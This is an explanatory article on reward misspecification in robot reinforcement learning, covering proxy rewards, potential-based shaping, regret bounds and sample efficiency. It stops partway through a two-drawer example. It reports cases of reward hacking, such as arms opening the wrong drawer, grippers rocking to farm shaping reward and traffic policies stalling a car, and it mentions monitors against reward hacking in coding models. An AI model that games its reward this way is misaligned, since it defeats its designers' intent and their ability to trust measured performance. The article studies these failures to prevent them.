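# Reward misspecification and sample efficiency in robot learning from scarce real-world data

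## What is reward misspecification, and why does scarce real-world data make it harder to deal with?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a reward function scores what it does, and a learning algorithm changes its behaviour to increase the total score. A reward function is misspecified when it differs from what the designer wants in a way that can lead to behaviour the designer would reject. This problem can occur wherever people use reinforcement learning, but it is harder to deal with in robotics because physical machines produce data slowly and wear out in the process. The designer therefore has few trials to teach the task and few chances to notice that the reward is wrong.

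In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted an attempt as a success if that drawer opened by at least 54 mm, and separately counted attempts where the arm failed at this and pulled out the upper drawer instead. These failures look competent because the arm grips a handle and pulls a drawer open. A reward for opening any drawer would give them the full score. They also scored close to the maximum on the reward models that the study tested, which are learned functions that score behaviour from video and a written instruction.

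### States, returns and two rewards

The *state* s of the arm and the cabinet at a given moment consists of the joint angles, the position of the gripper, and how far each drawer is open. The robot takes an *action* a, such as a velocity command to the gripper, and the state changes. The *policy* π maps what the robot observes to what it does. It is usually a neural network and often gives probabilities over actions instead of a single action. A *rollout* τ is one execution of the policy from a starting state to the end of the episode. A rollout on hardware is called a *trial*.

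The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, often with later ones discounted:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away (ten seconds for an arm that acts ten times a second) counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The same policy produces different rollouts, because a drawer may stick or a camera image may be noisy. Training therefore tries to raise the expected return J(π), the average of G over the rollouts of π.

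The *true reward* R would rank behaviours as the designer does, but it is usually not written down. In the drawer example, it would have to cover which drawer opens, how hard the arm pulls, and whether the mug on top of the cabinet is still standing afterwards. The *proxy reward* R̃ is the one the robot trains on, whether a person wrote it or a model learned it. J(π) is the expected true return of a policy π, and J̃(π) is its expected proxy return. The policy's *regret*, J(π∗) − J(π), is the expected true return it loses compared with the best possible policy π∗.

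### When a proxy is wrong

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward misspecified in a given environment when the policy that maximizes it, π̃, earns less true return than the optimal policy, π∗ (J(π̃) < J(π∗)). For example, a reward for opening any drawer is harmless on a cabinet with only one drawer, but can be misspecified on a cabinet with several.

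Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise than the real objective. They sort the resulting errors into misweighting, wrong ontology and wrong scope. In the drawer example, misweighting would be penalising force too little relative to speed. Wrong ontology would be measuring "the handle moved towards the robot" instead of "the drawer opened", since the arm can also move the handle by dragging the whole cabinet. Wrong scope would be using a camera that covers only the front of the cabinet, so that collisions elsewhere are not penalised.

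*Reward hacking* is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers, or fails to raise, the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return, J̃, never lowers the expected true return, J. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with J̃(π) < J̃(π′) but J(π) > J(π′). Suppose policy A opens the middle drawer in 30% of rollouts and otherwise achieves nothing, while policy B opens the middle drawer in 20% and the upper one in another 60%. A proxy worth 1 for any open drawer gives A an expected return of 0.3 and B 0.8. A true reward worth 1 for the middle drawer alone gives A 0.3 and B 0.2. Moving from A to B raises J̃ and lowers J, so this proxy is hackable.

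Unhackability is a very demanding property. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it, but hackable if the robot can randomise. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a true return of 1.5 and a proxy return of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 on both counts, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. They prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy return does not remove the problem.

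*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too strict to be useful, and argues that a good definition needs a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and a policy with high true return and low proxy return does little damage, since training is unlikely to find it. For a robot limited to a small number of trials, the practical question is which bad policies training will reach within those trials.

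Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) also question the idea of a single true reward in *Expectation Alignment*. They describe a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but who is mistaken about which switch leads there. Every reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore produces the wrong outcome. For this reason, they define misspecification relative to the person's expectations of which states the robot will reach or avoid. On this account, rereading the reward function cannot reveal the error. Somebody has to correct the supervisor's understanding of the robot, and the obvious way to do that is to watch the robot act, which requires trials on hardware.

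### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the trained arm fails to open the middle drawer in a test. The reward may be wrong, or it may be right but the training too short. Or both may have been adequate for the training scenes, but the test scene is new to the robot. An observer can't tell from the closed drawer alone which explanation is correct.

The difference between a wrong reward and too little training shows up if one splits the regret of the trained policy π:

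J(π∗) − J(π) = [J(π∗) − J(π̃)] + [J(π̃) − J(π)]

The left bracket is the loss in true return caused by the wrong reward, which remains even if training succeeds completely. The right bracket is the additional loss from incomplete training. It can be negative, because a half-trained policy may earn more true return than one fully optimized for a bad proxy. A low success rate reflects the sum of the two losses, so it doesn't by itself show how large each one is.

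Unfamiliar situations can also cause failures. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines *goal misgeneralization* as the case in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. A simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training a partner always took the correct route. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed it expertly and collected negative reward all the way. The training reward had been correct, but "follow the partner" had fitted it as well as "visit the spheres in order". When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

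That plainer loss is easy to produce on hardware. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a small arm whose policy for placing a cube in a tray worked the first time when run by itself, then failed five times out of five in continuous operation. Its demonstrations had all started from the arm's home position, but in continuous operation each attempt started wherever the last one had ended. Returning the arm to its home position between attempts fixed the problem. The policy had learned by imitation and had no reward, so changing a reward could not have fixed it.

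The proxy return of the failed rollouts helps to tell the cases apart. If the arm opens the wrong drawer and scores well, the reward is misspecified. If it scores badly in the scenes it trained on, it probably needs more training or a better algorithm. If it scores well in those scenes but badly on a new cabinet, the policy is failing to generalise. But this diagnosis requires rollouts and someone who can judge them. If the arm opens the wrong drawer in one rollout out of twenty, and rollouts are independent, 20 trials will miss the fault about 36% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 trials.

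### Why physical trials are scarce

A simulator can run 59 rollouts quickly, but on a physical arm they take time, and failed ones take the longest. Telrandhe and Sharma logged every attempt of an arm that ran two policies, one carrying a cube to a tray and the other bringing it back. In a first session of ten minutes, the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded in six. Successes took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures could run to the limit of about 48 seconds and took up 56% of the execution time. In later sessions under the same scheduling rule, with one of the policies retrained, that share was 27%. Rollouts therefore take the most robot time when the policy is still poor, which is when a learner needs them most.

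Someone or something also has to reset the scene between trials. On *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation without regular resets, success peaked just after each reset, then declined as objects scattered and finally dropped out of the robot's reach. A scripted routine that reset every unrecoverable scene raised task success from 14% to 64%. Opening a drawer poses a milder version of this problem, since the drawer has to be closed before the next trial.

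Exploration also wears down motors and gears. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, designed a four-legged robot around these constraints. It runs on mains power, has 3D-printed legs, and reverses direction at the edge of the arena so that nobody has to carry it back. It learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. Even so, they warn that the cheaper motors are more prone to wear and overheating. Reward is also harder to measure on a real robot. A simulator can report the exact position of everything, but Lupu and colleagues needed an overhead camera and printed markers to compute how far the robot had moved, and hence its reward.

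Safety concerns limit what data people will collect. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that nobody wants to gather dangerous failures at scale, and that the dominant practice of learning from expert demonstrations filters out the failures that do occur. A designer would need recordings of these failures to check whether a reward penalises the right things.

Supervision is another difficulty. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. A VLA is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Their method labels each episode with its outcome and lets experts take over to correct mistakes. These human interventions speed up learning, but in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al.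 (2026) describe the constant vigilance that interventions demand as a bottleneck, because people tire, react late and cost money.

### Trials, judgements and rounds

*Sample efficiency* means needing few interactions with the environment to reach a given performance. This definition counts only robot trials, but human judgements (success or failure labels, comparisons between two rollouts, corrections by hand) can also be scarce, as can opportunities for the designer to revise the reward and train again. Claims of efficiency often refer to one of these three and give little information about the others. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) needed only 19.1 minutes of online robot data on average to bring a pretrained VLA to perfect test scores on real manipulation tasks, but an operator stood by to intervene, most often early in training. By contrast, a learned reward model spares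 people the labelling, but the training run that uses it may require thousands of rollouts.

One round of revision uses all three. In the procedure of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the designer first trains a policy on the current proxy, then collects rollouts from that policy and from a reference policy, perhaps an older or simpler one. A person says which rollout in each pair is better, and an algorithm uses those answers to fit a correction to the proxy. The designer then has to train the policy again to find out how the robot behaves under the corrected reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this loop in simulators and computed the preferences from a known true reward, so they avoided the physical trials and human judgements that a robotics laboratory would need.

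How long a round would take on a real arm depends greatly on the learning algorithm. Dong and colleagues used 8,000 to 20,000 steps per task at ten steps a second, or 13 to 33 minutes of motion. A single simulated training run by Luo and colleagues took 5,040 rollouts. At 48 seconds each, the time limit on Telrandhe and Sharma's arm, those rollouts would take 67 hours without a pause. Luo and colleagues consider it feasible for a person to label one pass of 120 to 512 rollouts from video, but the reason to use a learned reward is to avoid labeling all 5,040.

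Automated reward design multiplies the amount of training required. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes candidate rewards. The round tests eight candidates, using each to train a policy for a million simulated steps. At ten steps a second, a physical arm would have to move continuously for more than nine days to complete that round. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) also identifies full policy training as the reason evaluating each candidate reward is resource-intensive.

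Buying more robots does not fully solve this. Eight arms can shorten a round, but the designer still has to see how a policy behaves under one reward before deciding how to change it. Rescoring old recordings under the new reward helps only partly, because they show what the old policy did. Designers normally revise rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes accounts from the researchers behind eight publications, all of whom had tuned their rewards by hand until the resulting policy looked satisfactory.

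### Sparse and dense rewards

How often the reward gives any information is the design choice that most directly links reward misspecification to data scarcity. A *sparse reward* arrives only when the task is complete, for example 1 if the middle drawer is open by 54 mm and 0 otherwise. It leaves the method to the robot and gives the designer little to get wrong, but completion still has to be measured. Dong and colleagues used sparse rewards to avoid task-specific engineering, and relied on *success detectors*, rules that decide whether a rollout completed the task. For scooping candy, the rule counted pixels of the right colour. Their detectors were over 95% accurate, so they could still occasionally misjudge a rollout.

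A sparse reward gives the robot no guidance before its first success. If an arm opens the drawer by luck in one trial out of a hundred, and each trial takes 48 seconds, it will need 80 minutes of trials on average to get its first reward. A *dense reward* gives guidance throughout the trial, for instance by adding a little for each centimetre the gripper moves towards the handle and more for each millimetre the drawer slides. Adding such terms is called *reward shaping*. It lets the arm start learning from its first trial, but each term is a guess about what progress looks like. If the code rewards closeness to any handle, for example, the arm also gets reward for hovering beside the upper drawer when it is supposed to open a different one.

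Scarce trials thus push designers towards dense rewards and leave them fewer rollouts to catch a term that rewards the wrong behaviour. In principle, potential-based shaping avoids this tradeoff, because it adds guidance in a restricted mathematical form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

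## Does a reward that is faster to learn from have to be less faithful?

A reward that is faster to learn from is not necessarily less faithful. A designer can add guidance to a sparse reward without changing how the reward ranks any two policies, but this alone does not guarantee that the robot will learn faster. The result below that does guarantee faster learning requires that the guidance never underestimate the value of a good state by too much, which is hard to check with few trials.

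### Why an accurate reward can be unusable

A robot that is rewarded only for completing a task must complete it by chance before it gets any reward. Suppose a task takes ten choices in a row, each between two options, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. Random choices get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. At 48 seconds per attempt, that is almost 14 hours of robot time before the first reward. Twenty choices would take more than a million attempts, or about 19 months.

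In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) say that purely random exploration requires exponentially many samples. Algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states do better, but in the worst case they still have to visit every state at least once. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million configurations, and the positions of the drawers add still more states.

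*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) attributes the benefit of shaping to a shorter *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives information about it. For a robot learning to open a drawer, the horizon can be as long as the whole rollout if the reward is sparse, or as short as a single step if the robot is rewarded for each centimetre of approach.

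### A gripper that earns more by rocking

In a simple example, a gripper starts 10 cm from a drawer and moves 1 cm per step, either towards the drawer or away from it. The designer gives a reward of 10 for opening the drawer, which ends the episode, and adds 1 for each centimetre of approach, with no penalty for retreating. Without discounting, going straight to the drawer and opening it earns 10 + 10 = 20, while rocking back and forth for 100 steps earns 50, because half of the steps are towards the drawer. With only the sparse reward for opening the drawer, the two policies would earn 10 and 0, so the dense reward reverses their order.

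The gripper could earn even more, 65, by rocking for 90 steps and then opening the drawer at the last moment. A policy that observes only the gripper's position can't do this because it can't keep track of time.

A larger reward for opening would fix this only up to a certain episode length. The reward would have to exceed 40 to outweigh 100 steps of rocking, and 90 if the episode lasted 200 steps.

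Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away from it, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping.

### Guidance that cancels out

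The natural repair is to charge the gripper for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form such a repair should take. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as how many centimetres the gripper has covered. Whenever an action a takes the robot from s to s′, the designer adds this to the reward:

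F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F does not change which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from positive linear rescaling of the reward, no other form of change preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A different addition may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know something about that environment to be sure.

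To prove the first part, follow a rollout through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up its shaping rewards, discounted like any others:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both copies carry the same discount, so they cancel. What remains is

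γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The policy doesn't affect where the rollout starts, so −Φ(s₀) changes the expected return of every policy equally. The other term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to set Φ(sₙ) to zero. The expected return of any policy π under the shaped reward is then J(π) minus the average of Φ(s₀). This preserves the order of all policies and the gaps between their expected returns, so a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward is nearly optimal under the other. The shaped reward therefore meets even the strict definition of unhackability by Skalse and colleagues, with the original reward treated as the true one.

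In the gripper example, let γ = 1 and let Φ be the number of centimetres covered, or zero once the episode has ended. A step forward now gives a reward of 1 and a step back gives −1, so rocking back and forth for 100 steps gives a total of 0. A gripper that goes straight to the drawer gets 9 over its first nine steps. The tenth step opens the drawer and ends the episode, so the potential drops from 9 to 0 and the reward for that step is 10 − 9 = 1. The total is 10, the same as with the sparse reward, but the gripper gets a useful signal at every step.

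| Policy | Reward for opening only | Plus 1 per cm of approach | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the drawer and open it | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Rock for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Rock for 90 steps, then open the drawer | 10 | 65 | 10 |

### The end of the episode and the missing γ

The potential has to be zero in every final state, a condition that is easy to get wrong. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first gives 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ, so the worthless state gives more whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero does not solve this, because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

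Grześ also points out that a time limit creates final states, since the episode stops wherever the robot is. Suppose the designer of the gripper's reward forgets this and leaves all potentials in place at the end. Hovering 9 cm along the path until time runs out then earns 9. A riskier policy that opens the drawer in 40% of rollouts, and otherwise ends up back at the start, earns 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average. Hovering therefore earns more under the shaped reward, although it never opens the drawer. With zero potential at the end, hovering earns 0 and the riskier policy averages 4.

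Leaving out the γ in front of Φ(s′) causes a different fault. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to estimate task progress from several camera views and used its estimates as potentials. They show that rewarding the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while discounting returns amounts to rewarding time spent in states with high progress. Written out, the sum over an endless episode is

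−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

A robot can collect this reward by stopping just short of the goal. When Tan and colleagues removed the potential-based form in tests on three real tasks, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robot reached states that scored well and stayed there.

Potential-based shaping preserves the reward it is added to, including its faults. Tan and colleagues gave the success reward whenever their model's progress estimate reached 0.95. In a separate test on 180 real rollouts, the model classified 92.8% of outcomes correctly. If such a model mistakes the upper drawer for the middle one, the robot gets the success reward for opening the wrong drawer, and the theorem guarantees only that shaping will not make this error worse.

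### Faithful guidance can still be slow

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how soon the robot finds it. Many learning algorithms store a *Q-value* for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action in that state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an algorithm makes the same updates whether it receives potential-based rewards or starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-values. Shaping of this kind can therefore speed up learning by giving the robot better initial estimates, but a poor potential can slow it down.

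Potential-based shaping can fail to help even with the best possible potential, the *optimal value* V\*(s), which is the highest expected return available from state s. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used this potential in a 25-by-25 grid. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent soon learned short routes to the goal. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. A designer can choose the initial values directly when they are stored in a table, but this is harder when a neural network produces them.

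Discounting also distorts the signal for small movements. Müller and Kudenko show that when potentials are positive, an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward if

δ < (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ

With γ = 0.99, a gripper that has covered 9 cm gets a negative shaping reward for any step that advances it less than about 0.9 mm. At ten steps a second, this penalizes an arm that approaches the handle at less than about 9 mm per second, even though it is getting closer. The ranking of policies is still correct because later rewards make up the difference, but the algorithm has not learned about those rewards early in training. Müller and Kudenko propose shifting all non-final potentials by a constant. This can correct the shaping reward for ordinary steps, but may create misleading rewards for steps that end the episode.

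A good shaping reward can reduce the number of trials a robot needs. On ten simulated tasks, Tan and colleagues reached 81.0% success with shaping and 79.9% with a sparse reward. The shaped runs took 395 rollouts to reach 80% of their final success rate, compared with 560 for the sparse runs. On eight real tasks, success was 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% with a sparse reward, but the sparse baseline used a different learning algorithm, so shaping may account for only part of the gap.

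### Ruling out half the maze

Gupta and colleagues set out to prove that a hint can save trials. In their setting, the designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value of each state and a factor β ≥ 1 such that

V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

The estimate can be wrong in many ways, but after multiplication by β it must never understate what a state is worth.

Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, builds on UCBVI, which explores through optimism. UCBVI counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses these counts to estimate where the actions lead. It then adds an exploration bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the count, and picks the action with the highest resulting value estimate. The algorithm therefore tends to favor unfamiliar actions until it has tried them often enough.

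UCBVI-Shaped uses the hint Ṽ to scale the bonus, so it explores low-value states less. Without a hint, the bonus has to allow for the largest possible return, which is H if an episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each. The algorithm also uses the hint to clip its value estimate for each state s to at most βṼ(s).

Clipping lets the algorithm skip parts of the environment. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.9, and the hint caps everything behind the left-hand door at 0.3. After the robot has gone through that door often enough to learn where it leads, even an optimistic estimate for going left falls below 0.9. The algorithm then stops choosing the door and leaves the rooms behind it unexplored. The bound on how many visits this takes grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two values, here 0.6. Halving the gap to 0.3 would quadruple the bound.

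The main theorem bounds the regret summed over T training episodes, so it includes what the robot loses while it is still learning. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the leading term is

HβṼₘₐₓ √(|S_remain| · |A| · T)

where |A| is the number of actions, Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest value in the hint, and S_remain is the set of states that the hint cannot rule out. A second term grows only logarithmically with T. The corresponding bound without a hint has H² in place of HβṼₘₐₓ and counts all states.

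Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies on one side. An uninformed algorithm explores both halves, but one with a good hint rules out the half without the goal. Halving the number of remaining states lowers the leading term of the regret bound by about 29%. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks as √(|S_remain|/T), so it reaches any given value in half as many episodes.

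In the simulated mazes, the full algorithm accumulated the least regret, and clipping usually contributed more than scaling the bonus. The gain was much larger in a double corridor, where one arm did not lead to the goal, than in a single corridor, which had no such arm to rule out. Looser hints did little harm in an open grid but slowed learning considerably in corridors, where only a few paths led to the goal.

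### When the hint is wrong

The result assumes a finite set of states that the algorithm can count, a known reward function, and a β large enough to satisfy the bound everywhere. Gupta and colleagues show that an algorithm can instead choose β from a list during training, and that the results are close to those for a known β when the hint is reasonably good.

If the bound fails on the best route, clipping can make the algorithm pass over that route permanently. Suppose the route is worth 0.9, the hint for it is 0.2 and β is 2. The algorithm caps its estimate at 0.4, twice the hint, and settles on another route worth 0.5, losing 0.4 in every episode. More data cannot correct this, because the cap applies however often the robot takes the better route. Gupta and colleagues did not test such a case, since all their hints stayed within the allowed range, but their proof depends on the estimates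 never falling below the true values.

A larger β protects against this mistake. With β = 5, the cap on the best route would be 1.0, which is above the route's value of 0.9. But a larger β also raises every other cap, so the algorithm can rule out fewer states. Potential-based shaping with the same bad hint might slow the robot down, but the best route would still be the best under the shaped reward. UCBVI-Shaped saves more exploration because it rejects some states based on the hint alone.

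### Camera images and continuous motion

The telescoping proof carries over fairly well to camera images, because it needs neither a list of states nor an accurate potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to take potentials from a vision language model and keep improving them during training. The proof does require that the same potential value be used when the robot arrives in a state and when it leaves.

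Learning algorithms that save robot time by storing past steps and training on them repeatedly can break this rule if the potentials change in the meantime. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the terms no longer cancel if the algorithm updates the potential of the state the robot enters but keeps the old potential of the state it leaves. If it updates both, the terms cancel, but the reward changes with every update, and a neural network has to keep relearning its value estimates. None of the theorems Bahrpeyma reviews covers how well this works. *Event2Reward* (2026) avoids the issue by freezing its learned progress model before policy training starts. It also sets the potential of terminal states to zero, both in simulation and on real robots.

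The guarantee for UCBVI-Shaped is harder to transfer to a real robot. Camera images and joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every state would look new, the visit counts would stay near one, and the exploration bonus would not shrink. An engineer can group similar states, but then the guarantee depends on whether states in the same group behave alike. Even with coarse groups, a bound that grows with the number of states is little help to someone planning a hundred trials on an arm with ten million configurations.

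### Why designers still use biased rewards

Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use unbiased potential-based shaping and usually write dense rewards by hand, accepting that these may be biased. One good reason is that many dense terms describe what the designer wants, not just how to get there. A penalty for pulling too hard should lower the return of a policy that yanks the drawer open. If the designer wrote it as a potential, the robot would lose reward when the force rose and regain it when the force fell. This cancellation keeps hints from biasing the policy, but it would also stop the penalty from discouraging hard pulls.

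Another reason is the limited budget. In the previous section's split of regret, potential-based shaping adds nothing to the loss from a wrong reward, but the loss from incomplete training may remain large. Suppose a biased reward produces a policy that opens the drawer 85% of the time after an hour of training, while a faithful reward would reach 95% after a week but still be near zero after an hour. A laboratory that has the robot for only an afternoon should choose the biased reward.

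Designers can also limit the bias. *DenseReward* (2026) adds a learned progress signal to a simulator's sparse success reward and scales the signal so that its total over an episode is comparable to the success reward. In simulation, the combined reward matched or improved on the sparse reward alone. In the gripper example, a designer could reduce the approach reward from 1 to 0.01 per centimetre. The robot would then receive 0.5 for rocking for 100 steps and 10.1 for opening the drawer directly. The approach reward could total at most 0.55, so it could reverse the ranking of two policies only if their success rates differed by less than 5.5 percentage points.

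Another option is to reduce the guidance as training proceeds. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that shrinks the shaping reward so that the original reward alone determines the best policy by the end of training. *AtomicRL* (2026) uses a similar schedule on long simulated manipulation tasks. In its experiments, which started from a weak policy, dense rewards sped up early learning, but rewards for whole subtasks gave better results than continuous progress rewards when used with the paper's own training algorithm. The paper's explanation is that persistent progress rewards dilute the signal for success and draw training towards local gains. Fading works only if the robot has enough trials to unlearn habits that the early reward encouraged. Otherwise, the bias in that reward can remain in the final policy.

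## Does more training make a wrong reward more harmful?

More training often makes a wrong reward more harmful, but not always. Flailing usually scores poorly under both the proxy and the true reward, so early training tends to improve both returns. Later, the policy may reach behaviour that the two rewards score differently. Whether it does depends partly on what the task allows and partly on whether the robot explores for itself or learns from a fixed set of recordings.

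### What a small error can cost

Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε at any step, so that |R̃(s, a) − R(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state and action. Over a whole rollout, the discounted errors add up to at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

The expected proxy return of any policy is therefore within ε/(1 − γ) of its expected true return. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) includes the same term in a standard result on how much a policy's value can differ between two models of an environment.

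Now suppose that training stops at a policy π whose expected proxy return is at most δ below the best possible. Its regret splits into three parts:

J(π∗) − J(π) = [J(π∗) − J̃(π∗)] + [J̃(π∗) − J̃(π)] + [J̃(π) − J(π)]

The two outer brackets each compare the returns of a single policy under the two rewards, so neither can exceed ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is at most δ, because no policy beats π by more than δ on the proxy. Adding these up gives

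J(π∗) − J(π) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100. With ε = 0.01, the first term is 2. More trials can shrink δ but not the first term. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2026) proves a related result for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the effect of random noise in the reward but can't remove a systematic bias.

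This is only an upper bound, and true return can fall while the bound improves. Suppose policy A earns a true reward of 0.50 per step, the maximum, and a proxy reward of 0.49. Policy B earns a true reward of 0.481 and a proxy reward of 0.491. Both proxy rewards are within 0.01 of the true ones. If further training moves the robot from A to B, δ falls from 0.1 to 0 and the bound falls from 2.1 to 2.0, but the actual regret rises from 0 to 1.9.

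The bound is usually far too loose. Timor and colleagues tested a version that also covers errors in a learned model of the environment's dynamics. It held in all 525 of their test configurations, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual error in return.

A more serious problem is that ε has to cover every state the robot might reach. A proxy that gives 1 for each step with any drawer open is wrong by 1 whenever only the upper drawer is open. That makes ε equal to 1 and the first term 200, twice the maximum return, so the bound gives no information. A designer who checked the proxy only on recordings of the middle drawer would measure zero error. *Correlated Proxies* rejects uniform error bounds because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

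### Sudden drops in four simulators

In an early systematic study, Pan and colleagues examined what happens as a learner gets better at maximising a faulty proxy. They wrote nine such proxies for four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and an insulin dispenser. They mostly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. They also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

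True reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. For four of them, it dropped suddenly when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed, while the true reward depended on commute times. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp. This raised average speed because most cars were on the highway, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations. Someone extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this change.

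Pan and colleagues tested the effect of training time only in Riverraid. The true reward favoured staying alive and flying smoothly, but the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Both returns rose at first, but the true return fell with further training. In the traffic simulator, giving the policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed roughly constant, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the drop.

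Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally did better on both, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which earn points.

Training can also reach a plateau. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extended the training of coding models on an easy dataset from 400 to 800 steps, and neither the hacking rate nor performance changed significantly. These were language models rather than robots, but the result shows that a policy can settle into a mixture of good and bad behaviour that does not get worse when training is doubled.

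### Why true return rises before it falls

*Goodhart's law* is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric explanation of how this happens when a policy is trained.

A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. In a finite environment, the occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid, and training moves the policy in roughly the direction that increases proxy return fastest.

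An example with two drawers shows what goes wrong. Suppose a robot arm has five minutes to open drawers that spring shut. The middle drawer takes 20 seconds to open and the upper one takes 10. The proxy reward counts every opening, but the owner wants only the middle drawer opened. An untrained policy opens each drawer three times.

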